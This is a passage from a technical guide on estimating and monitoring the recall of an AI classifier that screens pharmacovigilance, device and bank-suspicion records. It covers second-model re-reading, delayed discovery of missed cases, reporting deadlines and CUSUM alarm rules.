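Multiplying by 18,400 gives an estimated number of misses: 36, plus 46 for each case the model overlooked in the sample, minus 46 for each false alarm. This estimate is right on average however bad the model is, even with shared blind spots, because the human sample measures the model's average error on the same pile. That is its main advantage over a correction that uses error rates from another set of records.

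The usual formula then gives recall. If people had examined only some of the flagged records, the organisation would need a version for more complicated measures, such as the one in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026).

### When the correction narrows the interval

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the width of the interval depends mainly on how much the differences between human and model labels vary. In the constructed month, the variance of the estimate from people alone is about 46 times the number of misses. With prediction-powered inference, it is about 46 times the number of errors the second model makes across the whole pile. The interval therefore gets narrower only if the second model makes fewer than 20 errors in 18,400 records.

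That is a very high standard. A model that labelled every record harmless would make exactly 20 errors, so it would be 99.89% accurate but still leave the interval unchanged. The model with 18 false alarms and 2 overlooked cases also makes 20 errors, so it doesn't narrow the interval either.

Poor predictions can widen the interval, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. It adjusts the weight given to the model's predictions according to their quality, and a weight of zero gives the estimate from people alone. The table compares both versions with a simpler design, in which people check every record the second model picks out and use the rest of their 400 readings on a random sample of the others. The figures are standard errors of the estimated number of misses. With no second model, the standard error is 30.3.

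| Misses caught, of 20 | False alarms | Prediction-powered | With the best weight | Check all picks, sample the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 2 | 13.6 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 18 | 18 | 30.3 | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 92 | 65.6 | 28.0 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 18 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 27.0 |
| 0 | 18 | 41.8 | 30.3 | 31.0 |

The fourth column is optimistic, because staff would have to estimate the best weight from the same 400 readings. In most months those readings contain no misses, so staff would estimate a weight of zero.

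The usual interval formula also fails when disagreements are rare. With 20 errors in the pile, the 400 readings include none of them in about 65% of months. In those months the estimate is 36 misses, while the true number is 20, and the interval has zero width because the sampled differences are all zero. If the sample includes one false alarm, the estimate becomes −10. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that don't rely on the approximation behind this formula, but with so few disagreements they would probably be wide.

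The interval can also be too narrow if staff train or adjust the second model on the labels they later use to correct it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested this by simulation with 200 human labels. Fitting the predictor to those labels without allowing for the reuse produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting, which compares each label with a prediction from a model not trained on that label, raised this to 94.0%. An organisation that rewrites its prompt after each month's disagreements should therefore test the new prompt on new records.

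### Letting the second model choose what people read

Checking every pick does best in almost every row of the table because it removes the false alarms, and in the second row it takes only 36 readings. The remaining uncertainty comes from cases that both models miss. Checking every pick is an extreme form of weighted sampling, in which the picked records are certain to be read. Staff should shuffle the picked records in with the random ones, as they do with the known cases in a blind batch.

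More elaborate methods use the previous answers to choose each new record. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes one that favours records on which the model is uncertain, updates the model as labels arrive and corrects for the uneven chances of selection. On eight datasets it usually did better than an older method that must accept or skip each record in turn, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform random sampling, were mixed. The researchers also had to correct their first variance formula because it sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow.

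Uncertainty seems a poor guide for this kind of monitoring. If both models confidently dismiss complaints about a new product, a method that selects uncertain records will rarely choose them. Wu and colleagues require every remaining record to keep a minimum chance of selection, and these complaints would be selected almost only because of that minimum.

Whether the second model saves money depends on what it costs to run. If each of its labels cost a tenth as much as a human reading, labelling the whole pile would cost as much as 1,840 human readings. Adding the 400 readings people still do brings the total to 2,240. Spending that money on human readings alone would give a standard error of about 13, only slightly worse than the combined design's 10. If each label cost a hundredth as much, the same budget would pay for only 584 human readings, with a standard error of about 25, and the second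 model would clearly be worthwhile. Short complaints are probably much cheaper to label than Pinterest's images and videos, so a hundredth may be the more realistic figure.

### Do models miss the same cases?

Several recent studies have found that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on benchmark questions and on rating résumés. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a better second model may not be more independent of the first.

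In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These agreement figures don't carry over directly to sorting records, because two models that both wrongly call a record harmless have necessarily given the same wrong answer. The figures don't measure how often the models fail on the same record, which is what matters here. The 98.4% is more relevant and mildly encouraging, although with 15 models some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. It suggests that an organisation with several models should have people review any record that at least one model flags, since a majority vote would discard a lone correct answer. This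 would also produce more false alarms.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) came closer to measuring shared failure. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Events that surprise everyone would produce correlated errors even among models that reason differently, but they would also do so among human forecasters.

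None of these three studies tested models on rare reportable records, so the size of the overlap there is unknown, but it could well be large. A second model trained on the classifier's past labels would learn to miss the same kinds of records, and both models would fail on a phone transcript missing the word "overdose". Human reviewers would fail too if they read only the transcript, so they should have the recording.

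### What CIOMS advises

CIOMS allows for this use of a second model in its December 2025 report and calls it "AI-assisted human oversight". It suggests that an organisation could run an independent model in parallel with the main one, once or continuously.

It gives more specific advice on language models that grade generated text, such as summaries of side-effect reports. The grader should be a strong model, ideally distinct from the model it grades, and people typically need to calibrate it. Human evaluation remains the gold standard. These conditions also make sense for re-reading, but the Google and Writer models show that distinct models don't necessarily make independent errors, so human calibration matters more than the choice of supplier.

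CIOMS also warns of a vicious circle in which AI-generated information becomes part of the reference standard for developing later models. If staff retrain the classifier on the second model's labels, the two models will probably become more alike, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that their labels are correct. Staff should record whether a person or a model produced each stored label.

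### A test for a shared blind spot

Suppose a new product arrives and the classifier's misses rise from 20 to 95, so recall is 80%. The second model doesn't recognise the new complaints either and picks out only 5 of the 95 misses. People confirm those 5, and the organisation reports a recall of 380 / 385, or 98.7%. The report would be the same if the classifier had missed only 5 cases and the second model had found them all.

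Reviewers can tell these situations apart by reading a random sample of the records that both models set aside. If those records included 90 shared misses, reading 400 a month would find at least one miss in about 86% of months. If the organisation cut human reading to 40 records because it had a second model, the chance would fall to 18%.

Staff can also test for independence without any new reading by running the second model on every miss that people found in earlier random samples, provided nobody used those records to train or adjust it. Suppose it picks out 95% of flagged cases but only 2 of 5 past misses. If it were equally good at both, it would catch 2 or fewer of the 5 only about 0.1% of the time. Catching all 5 would be much weaker evidence for independence than catching 2 is against it, because the interval for 5 out of 5, given above, runs from 48% to 100%.

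When the second model finds cases the classifier missed, it can greatly reduce the work of showing that recall is above 90%. With people alone, it took about 7,400 readings a year to give a good classifier an 81% chance of passing. Suppose the second model catches 18 of the 20 misses each month, with 18 false alarms. People check its 432 picks over the year and read about 2,270 random records from the rest. If they find no more misses in that sample, the organisation has shown that recall is above 90% at the same level of confidence. This approach has about a 78% chance of succeeding and takes roughly 2,700 human readings.

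If the second model catches only 5 of the 20, the chance of passing with no further misses falls to about 30%, about what people could achieve alone with the same number of readings. The organisation has then paid for a model that adds almost nothing, but because of the random sample it doesn't claim a recall it can't support.

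## How is recall tracked on cases later found reportable?

*Known-case recall* is the share of known reportable cases that the classifier flagged at intake. The figure for a given month falls as more of that month's misses are discovered. It is easy to compute and useful for comparing months when the same amount of time has passed since each, but it almost always overstates the classifier's true recall.

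### How a set-aside record comes to light

A low-priority record can prove reportable by several routes:

- *Follow-up information.* The patient or a doctor sends more detail, and the employee who reads it goes back to the first message.
- *A complaint.* A customer asks why nobody replied, or the police ask about an account.
- *An inspection.* A regulator or auditor opens the file.
- *A look-back.* Staff notice a fault and re-read past low-priority records.
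- *The monthly sample.* A blind reviewer finds the case.

Staff should record how each case was found, because searching more finds more misses and lowers known-case recall even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose a month after intake, staff know of two misses in the constructed month, so known-case recall is 380 / 382, or 99.5%. A look-back on one product then finds six more, and the figure drops to 97.9% within a week. Publishing a second figure that leaves out misses found by look-backs and sampling helps readers avoid mistaking a change in search effort for a change in the classifier.

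### Linking a case to its original score

The system should keep each record's identifier and date of receipt, along with the original score, threshold and model version. When a case surfaces later, staff add how it surfaced, the date of discovery and the date they judged it reportable. They should never overwrite the original entries.

Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, study classifiers whose correct answers arrive late. They keep a similar queue of waiting records and distinguish the prediction made on arrival from refined predictions that an updated model makes while the record waits. Where the data had changed over time, the refined predictions recovered some of the performance lost to delay. Known-case recall, like the monthly sample, should use only the prediction made on arrival.

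Finding the original record can be difficult. The US drug rule *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires a company's report to include the date it received the information and a case number that stays the same in follow-up reports. But a case the classifier missed was never reported, so it may have no such number. The organisation therefore needs to number every record at intake and match later information on details such as the customer, the product's serial number and the date of the event. If nothing matches, the case may have been lost before it reached the classifier, which would be a fault in intake.

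The scores also have to be kept long enough to be useful. The drug rules require companies to keep records of known adverse experiences, including raw data, for 10 years. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires banks to keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years from filing. Neither provision mentions classifier scores, and the five-year period starts only when the bank files a report. An organisation should therefore set its own retention period for scores, at least as long as it intends to follow each cohort.

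### Which late cases count as misses?

A record later found reportable may not have been reportable when it arrived. Whether it was depends on what the organisation knew at intake and what the rule required on that date.

| What staff find later | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The record met the rule on arrival, and the classifier set it aside | Miss, in the month of receipt |
| The deciding fact was in the organisation's files but missing from the text the classifier read | Miss, with the cause recorded as missing input |
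| The deciding fact arrived in a later message | Not a miss for the first record; the later message counts in its own month, by its own score |
| The rule became broader after the record arrived | Leave out of recall and list separately |
| The rule was the same, but the organisation had misread it | Miss, and recount earlier months under the correct reading |
| The classifier flagged the record, but a person dismissed it or let it stall | Flagged; record it separately as a case lost after flagging |
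| The classifier set aside one record of the case but flagged another in time to meet the reporting deadline | Flagged |

In the second row, a caller may have said "overdose" on a recording while the transcript omitted the word. The organisation had that information, but the classifier did not receive it. US medical device rules similarly count any information in a manufacturer's possession as reasonably known to it when determining what its report must contain (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*).

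Bank transactions need an additional rule because suspicion can build up over several transactions. The reporting duty covers transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000, so a single $1,000 transfer may be unremarkable until four more follow. The case is then counted in the month when the facts first gave the bank reason to suspect something, which may be later than the month of the first transfer.

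These distinctions can change the measured recall. Suppose that after a year the classifier has caught 380 reportable cases, and staff know of 14 true misses, 10 records that became reportable through new facts and 6 that a broader rule brought in. Recall is 380 / 394, or 96.4%, if only the true misses count, and 92.7% if all 30 do. Whoever runs the classifier has a reason to attribute a missed case to new facts, so the adjudicator from the blind re-review should decide which group each case belongs to. The adjudicator should first read the record as it arrived, without seeing its score.

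A misread reporting rule can be harder to detect than a bad classifier. In early 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined how Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, handled reports of side effects. The process they criticised did not involve AI. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) describes a written procedure that let staff reject a report if the person making it believed the drug was not to blame. The company rejected the case of a consumer who was disabled by a stroke while taking liraglutide, another of its drugs, because the consumer said the stroke was unrelated to the drug. US rules cover any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". The company's own analysis found the exclusion consistent with foreign rules but not with US rules.

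A classifier trained on those decisions would probably have set such reports aside. Blind reviewers following the same procedure would have agreed with it, so the monthly sample would have shown no misses of this kind. Somebody has to compare the reviewers' instructions with the regulation to find them.

### Following one cohort for a year

A *cohort* is all the records received in the same month. In the constructed example month, the classifier flagged 380 reportable cases and missed 20, which are discovered gradually.

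| Age of the cohort | Misses known | Known-case recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| At intake | 0 | 100% |
| 1 month | 2 | 99.5% |
| 6 months | 9 | 97.7% |
| 12 months | 14 | 96.4% |
| If every miss surfaced | 20 | 95% |

Six of the misses are still unknown after a year. Following the cohort for longer brings measured recall closer to its true value, but some misses will never be found.

A chart of known-case recall by month of receipt can make a classifier appear to improve when it hasn't, because newer cohorts have had less time for their misses to be found. Every cohort here has a true recall of 95%, but at the end of December, known-case recall is 96.4% for the year-old cohort from the previous December, 97.7% for June's, and 99.5% for November's.

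The same effect can hide a real decline. Suppose that in November the classifier misses 40 of 400 reportable cases instead of 20 and that, as before, a tenth of the misses are found within a month.

| Month of receipt | Known-case recall at the end of December | Known-case recall at one month old | True recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous December | 96.4% | 99.5% | 95% |
| June | 97.7% | 99.5% | 95% |
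| November | 98.9% | 98.9% | 90% |

In the second column, November looks like the best month, although its true recall is the worst. In the third column, where every cohort is one month old, November is slightly worse than the others. To make this comparison, staff need the date they judged each case reportable, so that they can reconstruct what they knew about June's records at the end of July.

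Comparing cohorts at the same age removes the bias, but the counts are still noisy. November's drop comes from having four known misses instead of two. If known misses follow a Poisson distribution, an unchanged classifier that averages two would have four or more about 14% of the time. At six months, the counts would be 18 and 9, and an unchanged classifier would have 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time, but the organisation would have to wait that long for the stronger evidence. The comparison also assumes that staff searched both cohorts equally hard.

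### Projecting the misses still to come

With enough old cohorts, an organisation can estimate how many more misses it will find in a young cohort. In the example, 2 of the 14 misses known after a year were known after a month, so multiplying the one-month count by 7 estimates the one-year count. At six months the factor is 14 / 9, or about 1.6.

The one-month projection, which multiplies known misses by 7, is very rough. Known misses of 0, 2 and 4 project to 0, 14 and 28, which put twelve-month recall at 100%, 96.4% and 93.1%. In about 14% of cohorts, no misses would surface in the first month, so the projected recall would be 100%.

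The projection also assumes that misses keep surfacing at the same pace. Suppose a new complaint form prompts customers to write sooner, so that 6 of the eventual 14 misses surface within a month. Multiplying by the old factor of 7 gives 42 misses and a recall of 90%, so the classifier appears to have gotten worse when customers are only complaining sooner. Even a perfect projection would estimate only the 14 misses that will be known after a year, because the old cohorts contain no information about the six that are still hidden.

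### Filling in labels that have not arrived

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, correct for delay differently. Until a record's verdict arrives, they count the record using the classifier's *calibrated probability* that it is positive. The verdict then replaces the probability. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the records given a 1% chance of being positive are positive.

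They demonstrate the problem on an artificial stream in which positives took 60 steps to confirm and negatives took 5. Recall computed from confirmed labels was 0.859, but true recall was 0.711. They attribute the gap to confirmed labels over-representing whichever class is confirmed first, but recall depends only on the positives, so extra confirmed negatives can't change it. The result also comes from a single run, in which the classifier may have happened to do better on the older positives, which were the ones already confirmed. In 200 runs of another artificial stream with similar delays, recall from confirmed labels alone was almost unbiased, averaging 0.003 too low. With the correction, it averaged 0.055 too high.

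Known-case recall is inflated for a different reason. Staff confirm flagged reportable cases within days but learn about missed ones months later or never, so the known cases include too few misses. An experiment that gives all positives the same delay doesn't reproduce this inflation.

Prati and de Faria also compare their method with *inverse-probability weighting*, the principle behind the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the monthly sample. They reversed the usual gap in labels, so that every unflagged record eventually received a label but only 10% of flagged records did. This might happen when a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The averages below come from 200 runs without label delay.

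| Method | Average error in recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Available labels only | −0.434 | 0.062 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | −0.030 | 0.141 |
| Corrected estimator | +0.013 | 0.025 |

Weighting was nearly right on average but varied much more from run to run. It also requires the correct probability that each case is checked. When that probability depended on the true label and the weights ignored this, weighting overstated recall by 0.227, compared with 0.031 for the corrected estimator. For the same reason, misses found through complaints can't be weighted.

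The comparison had a different result on real card transactions with simulated checks and delays. Weighting gave an estimate within 0.005 of the true recall when it used exact probabilities and included all past records. The corrected estimator was 0.010 too low without delay and about 0.14 too low with delay.

The corrected estimator is a poor choice for low-priority records because, like a sum of the classifier's scores, it depends on accurate probabilities. The true miss rate in the constructed month is 0.109%. If the calibrated probabilities averaged 0.05%, the estimate would be about 9 misses and 97.6% recall, whereas an average of 0.2% would give about 37 misses and 91.2% recall. Calibration would also be less accurate if staff treated every record without a complaint as harmless, because the model would then be trained to treat its undiscovered misses as correct decisions. Weighting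 the monthly sample avoids both problems.

### Estimating the hidden misses from overlap

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. To count fish, biologists catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish.

For misses, the two catches are two routes of discovery. If complaints find *A* misses, inspections find *B*, and both find *D*, then

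estimated misses = *A* × *B* / *D*.

Suppose twelve cohorts, each followed for a year, have 240 misses between them. Complaints found 120 of these and inspections found 96, with 48 found by both. Staff know of 120 + 96 − 48 = 168 misses, or 14 per cohort. The estimated total is 120 × 96 / 48 = 240, which matches the true number. The classifier caught 4,560 of the 4,800 reportable cases, so recall is 95%.

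The method works here because the two routes are independent, so an inspector is no more likely to find a miss that somebody complained about than one that nobody did. In practice the routes often won't be independent, because a death may prompt both a complaint and an inspection, while a vague report of a bad reaction prompts neither.

Suppose half of the 240 misses are conspicuous, and each of these has an 80% chance of being found through complaints and a 70% chance through inspections. For the other half, the chances are 20% and 10%. The two lists still contain 120 and 96 misses, but about 70 are now on both. The estimated total falls to about 165, not much more than the 146 staff already know about, and recall appears to be 96.5%.

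Dependence can also make the estimate of misses too high. If staff remove complaint cases from the files that inspectors examine, the overlap shrinks. With only 24 cases on both lists, the estimate is 480 misses and recall appears to be 90.5%. Separate estimates for conspicuous and quiet cases would help in principle, but the expected overlap for quiet cases would be only two or three. The estimate for that group would be 144 with an overlap of two and 96 with an overlap of three.

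The monthly random sample solves the independence problem because a computer's random draw does not depend on who complains. It also allows a simpler calculation, in which staff count every miss found by the other routes once, then add 46 for each sampled miss that no other route found. With 168 misses known from other routes and one or two more from the year's samples, the estimate is 214 or 260 misses.

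If reviewers make no mistakes, this combined estimate is right on average and has a standard error of about 58 misses for the year, compared with about 105 for the sample alone. It requires staff to keep recording complaints about cases the sample has already found. If they phone the customer as soon as the sample finds the case, the customer may never complain, and the organisation will wrongly add 46 misses for a case that a complaint would have revealed anyway.

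### What the law requires when a late case turns up

Finding a late case creates an immediate duty to report it, and the deadline may already have passed. US rules differ on when the reporting period begins.

| Type of record | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected harm from a marketed drug | The company first receives the information | 15 calendar days |
| Death, serious injury or certain malfunctions involving a device | The manufacturer receives or otherwise becomes aware of the information | 30 calendar days |
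| Suspicious bank transaction | The bank first detects facts that may justify a report | 30 calendar days, or up to 60 if it has no suspect |

Suppose a record arrives on 3 March, staff draw the monthly sample on 1 April, and a reviewer identifies the record as reportable on 10 April. The drug deadline was 18 March and the device deadline, counted from receipt, was 2 April. A bank that first detected the case through this review would have until 10 May. A monthly check can therefore measure a drug company's recall, but it will find most of the serious, unexpected cases after their deadlines. Reviewers can catch a few in time by reading the newest records first and forwarding each apparent miss the same day.

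For drugs, the date of the reviewer's finding doesn't reset the reporting deadline. The rule in the eCFR is different for drugs still under investigation, where the 15 days run from the sponsor's decision that the information qualifies. For marketed drugs, new information about a case already reported as serious and unexpected brings a separate 15-day deadline for a follow-up report. Harms that are not both serious and unexpected generally go into quarterly or annual reports, so a company that finds one late may still be able to report it on time.

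It seems safest for device manufacturers to count the 30 days from when they receive a complaint, even if only software has scored it. They might argue that nobody was aware of such a complaint, because the definition of becoming aware refers to an employee who has acquired the information (govinfo, 2021). But the 30-day rule also mentions receiving the information, and neither passage deals with software. A manufacturer that later obtains required information missing from its first report must send a supplemental report.

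Banks have more room for interpretation because their deadline is counted from detection. According to guidance reposted in BankersOnline's *When Does the 30-Day Time Period*, a bank usually does more research after it identifies unusual activity. A cautious bank would still record when the reviewer first became suspicious as a possible starting date. If the laundering is continuing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

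Repeat reports on continuing activity can also distort recall. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) describes an optional timetable in which the bank detects the activity on day 0 and files a report on day 30, a 90-day period ends on day 120, and the bank files again by day 150. Both reports concern the same activity, so the bank should count them as one case. Otherwise, each new filing on a long-running case that the classifier flagged once would raise recall.

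At Novo Nordisk, some deadlines passed even though staff had already seen the reports. The company learned on 9 December 2024 that a consumer taking semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, had reported suicidal thoughts. The case entered medical review a week later, but nobody reviewed it until 3 February 2025, during the FDA inspection. The company submitted it on 5 February, 58 days after learning of it instead of within the required 15. In another case, staff rejected a report of a death because they had no patient identifier, but the inspectors found one in the source documents.

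If a classifier had flagged these reports at intake, neither failure would have affected its known-case recall. An organisation therefore needs to measure separately how many reportable cases it submits on time. It may also need to follow cohorts for longer than a year. BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals* notes that some of the company's reports were more than 800 days late, according to the inspection report.

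The FDA's letter concerns reporting, and Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026) notes that the agency did not say whether the drug had caused the deaths or other harms. Novo Nordisk (2026) responded that it had taken steps to address the agency's observations and would continue to.

The company had discovered part of the problem itself, and in April 2024 it opened an internal investigation into reports its staff had wrongly rejected as unrelated to its drugs. It closed the investigation in December without confirming that it had submitted all of those reports. It later told the FDA that it had submitted the urgent ones by 6 February 2025, but the agency could not verify this because the company had not supplied every case number and submission date. The entry for each late case should therefore include the case number and submission date, and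 staff should keep it open until they have confirmed the submission.

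## Which trends should prompt revalidation?

*Revalidation* is a fresh, documented test of whether the classifier still meets its acceptance criteria for its intended use. It takes a lot of expert reading, so an organisation should decide beforehand which results will prompt it. With 400 readings a month, a rule that seldom raises false alarms takes about half a year to detect a fall in recall from 95% to 85%. Pooling several months' misses shortens the wait a little, and tripling the number of records read shortens it much more. Other signals, such as a sudden change in the number of flagged records, often appear sooner, but they don't measure recall.

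### False alarms and delay

Suppose recall falls to 85% while the organisation still receives 400 reportable cases a month. Misses rise from 20 to 60 a month, and the expected number of misses in a sample of 400 rises from 0.43 to 1.30. A monthly sample will often contain no misses or only one at either level of recall, so staff need a rule for deciding how many are too many.

A simple rule is to raise an alarm whenever a month's sample contains three or more misses. If misses follow a Poisson distribution, this happens in about 1% of months at 95% recall, or one false alarm about every 101 months. If recall falls to 85%, it happens in about 14% of months, so staff notice the fall after about 7 months on average. Lowering the limit to two shortens the average delay to 2.7 months but causes a false alarm every 14 months, while raising it to four reduces false alarms to one every 79 years but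 lengthens the delay to 23 months.

Statisticians call these averages *average run lengths*, which *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) defines as the mean number of plotted points until the first alarm. An average can mislead because the actual waits vary so much. Under the three-miss rule, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 11%, and the chance that a fall to 85% goes unnoticed for more than a year is 16%. An organisation may therefore prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period. A worked example in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) keeps this chance below 10% over 56 time points, whereas under the three-miss rule it is about 43% over 56 months.

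*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on monitoring clinical risk models by patient subgroup, reports the same trade-off in 48 test runs, each containing a deliberate shift. Doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 and raised the median delay among those detected from zero to two monitoring windows. At the lower threshold, false alarms averaged one every 10 windows, but that average doesn't describe most runs because all 59 came from 11 of them.

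### Adding up misses with a CUSUM

The three-miss rule ignores every month but the latest. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. If *x* is the number of adjudicated misses in month *t*, then

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x* − 0.8), starting from *S*(0) = 0.

Staff raise an alarm when *S* exceeds 2.5. The *reference value*, 0.8, lies between the expected counts at 95% and 85% recall, so *S* tends to fall when recall is good and rise when it is poor. The formula takes the maximum with zero because a negative total, built up over a long run of good months, would delay a later alarm.

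The reference value comes from comparing how probable each month's count is at the two levels of recall. For Poisson counts, the best choice is the difference between the two means divided by the logarithm of their ratio, which is 0.87 / ln 3, or about 0.79.

Here is the calculation for nine months.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misses in the sample | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
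| *S* | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The total passes 2.5 in month nine, although no single month had three misses.

To find the run lengths, staff can treat the total as a *Markov chain*, a process whose next value depends only on its present one. *S* is always a multiple of 0.2, so it has 13 possible values before an alarm. For each value, the expected wait for an alarm is one month plus the average of the expected waits from the values that could come next. Solving these 13 equations gives a false alarm about every 113 months and a delay of about 5.6 months. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* documents free software that does this calculation. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* recommends a Markov chain over simulation for a similar chart, because the results were close and simulation took about 300 times as long.

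These figures assume that the total starts at zero, so they are what *An Approach to Statistical Process Control that is New, Nonparametric, Simple* (2019) calls zero-state run lengths. If the total is already above zero when recall falls, the delay will be shorter.

| True recall | Expected misses in 400 readings | Months to an alarm, three-miss rule | Months to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
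| 95% (false alarms) | 0.43 | 101 | 113 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 17 | 13 |
| 85% | 1.30 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 1.74 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The gain is small for the fall to 85% and almost zero for the fall to 80%, because a large fall soon produces a month with three misses anyway. The gain is larger for small, persistent falls. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a more striking case in escalator maintenance, where a CUSUM raised an alarm by the 16th observation and a chart that tested each observation separately never did.

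A CUSUM also helps more if the organisation wants false alarms to be very rare. R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* gives an example in which the mean count triples from 0.52 to 1.56, much as it would here with about 480 readings a month. The calculated reference value of 0.948 and limit of 3.832 give a false alarm every 500 months and a delay of 7 months. An alarm at four or more misses in a single month would have almost the same false-alarm rate but a delay of about 13.5 months.

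After installing a new version, staff can restart the total above zero, which is called a *head start*. According to JMP, a statistical software maker, a head start has little effect when a process is sound and speeds up the response when the process is faulty from the beginning. In the constructed example, starting at 1.2 shortens the delay from 5.6 months to 4.1 but makes false alarms slightly more frequent, with one every 106 months instead of every 113.

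Industrial users normally set the baseline from historical data, but that would be risky here because there are so few misses. Five misses in a year's samples are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.97 a month. If staff took the average of a poor first year as normal, poor recall would become the standard on the chart. It seems better to set the baseline from the recall the organisation accepted when it validated the classifier.

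### Reading more records

Sample size matters more than the choice of rule. With 1,300 readings, the expected number of misses is 1.41 at 95% recall and 4.24 at 85%, so the two levels are much easier to tell apart.

| Readings a month | Rule | Months between false alarms | Months to notice a fall to 85% |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 400 | Three or more misses | 101 | 7.0 |
| 400 | CUSUM, reference value 0.8, limit 2.5 | 113 | 5.6 |
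| 1,300 | Five or more misses | 68 | 2.4 |
| 1,300 | CUSUM, reference value 2.5, limit 3 | 165 | 2.7 |

All four rules need a few thousand readings to detect the fall, about 2,800 for the first and 3,100 for the third. The larger sample collects them sooner, which matters because the classifier misses 40 extra reportable cases each month at 85% recall. That is 280 cases over 7 months, compared with about 96 over 2.4 months. An organisation can use these figures to decide whether the extra 900 readings a month are worthwhile.

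### Updating after every reading

Staff can look for a trend before the end of the month by charting the time, or the number of records, between one miss and the next, as quality engineers often do for rare events. On average, reviewers read 920 low-priority records for each miss at 95% recall and about 307 at 85%.

A CUSUM can work the same way by subtracting 0.002 for each record read and adding 1 for each miss. Three misses within about 250 records, or four within about 750, would then push the total past 2.5. The organisation could act on the day it confirms the last miss. The average delay would still be several months, because reviewers have to read enough records for the misses to appear.

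*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart of this kind for births, updated after each delivery. The chart tracked newborns with low Apgar scores, a measure of a baby's condition just after birth, against a baseline rate of 0.44%. Over a year there were 27 such babies, ten more than expected, and the chart signalled periods when the rate had risen. According to the paper, a signal doesn't necessarily mean that performance has deteriorated, and any investigation should begin by checking the data.

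### Looking every month without fooling oneself

Acting whenever a month's 95% interval for estimated recall excludes the target produces too many false alarms, because each interval has its own chance of being wrong. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) simulated 36 monthly checks of a risk model and found that all 36 ordinary intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of runs. Lewis and colleagues argue that stopping a document search at the first satisfactory estimate is a problem for the same reason.

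A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, each calculated from all the data so far. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, they all contain the true value, however often staff look. With 150 expected events a month, Xu's sequences contained the true value at all 36 looks in about 99% of runs. The guarantee holds only while the true value stays constant, so Xu detects changes by starting a new sequence every month and raising an alarm when the sequences have no value in common.

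A related method gives a guaranteed false-alarm rate with simpler arithmetic. Each month, staff calculate *E*, the probability of the observed count at 85% recall divided by its probability at 95%. In the constructed example *E* is about 0.42 × 3^*x*, so a month without misses gives 0.42 and a month with two gives 3.8. They then update a running figure,

*D*(*t*) = (1 + *D*(*t* − 1)) × *E*, starting from *D*(0) = 0.

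With an alarm limit of 20, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, and usually longer. For the nine months above, *D* is 0.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.9, 2.4, 1.4, 9.1, 12.8 and 51.9, so it also gives an alarm in month nine. Raising the limit to 100 raises that minimum to 100 months, but *D* would not have reached the higher limit by month nine.

Such protection can make detection much slower. In one of Xu's simulations, a monitor designed to ignore changes in the overall number of events took a median of 45 months to detect a real weakening of the model. An ordinary CUSUM took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the overall number had changed.

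Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that monitoring should have stated error rates of this kind. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan. They propose testing for changes in the incoming data separately from losses in performance, and setting the largest tolerable loss in advance. In the constructed example, the organisation might tolerate a drop from 95% to as low as 90%.

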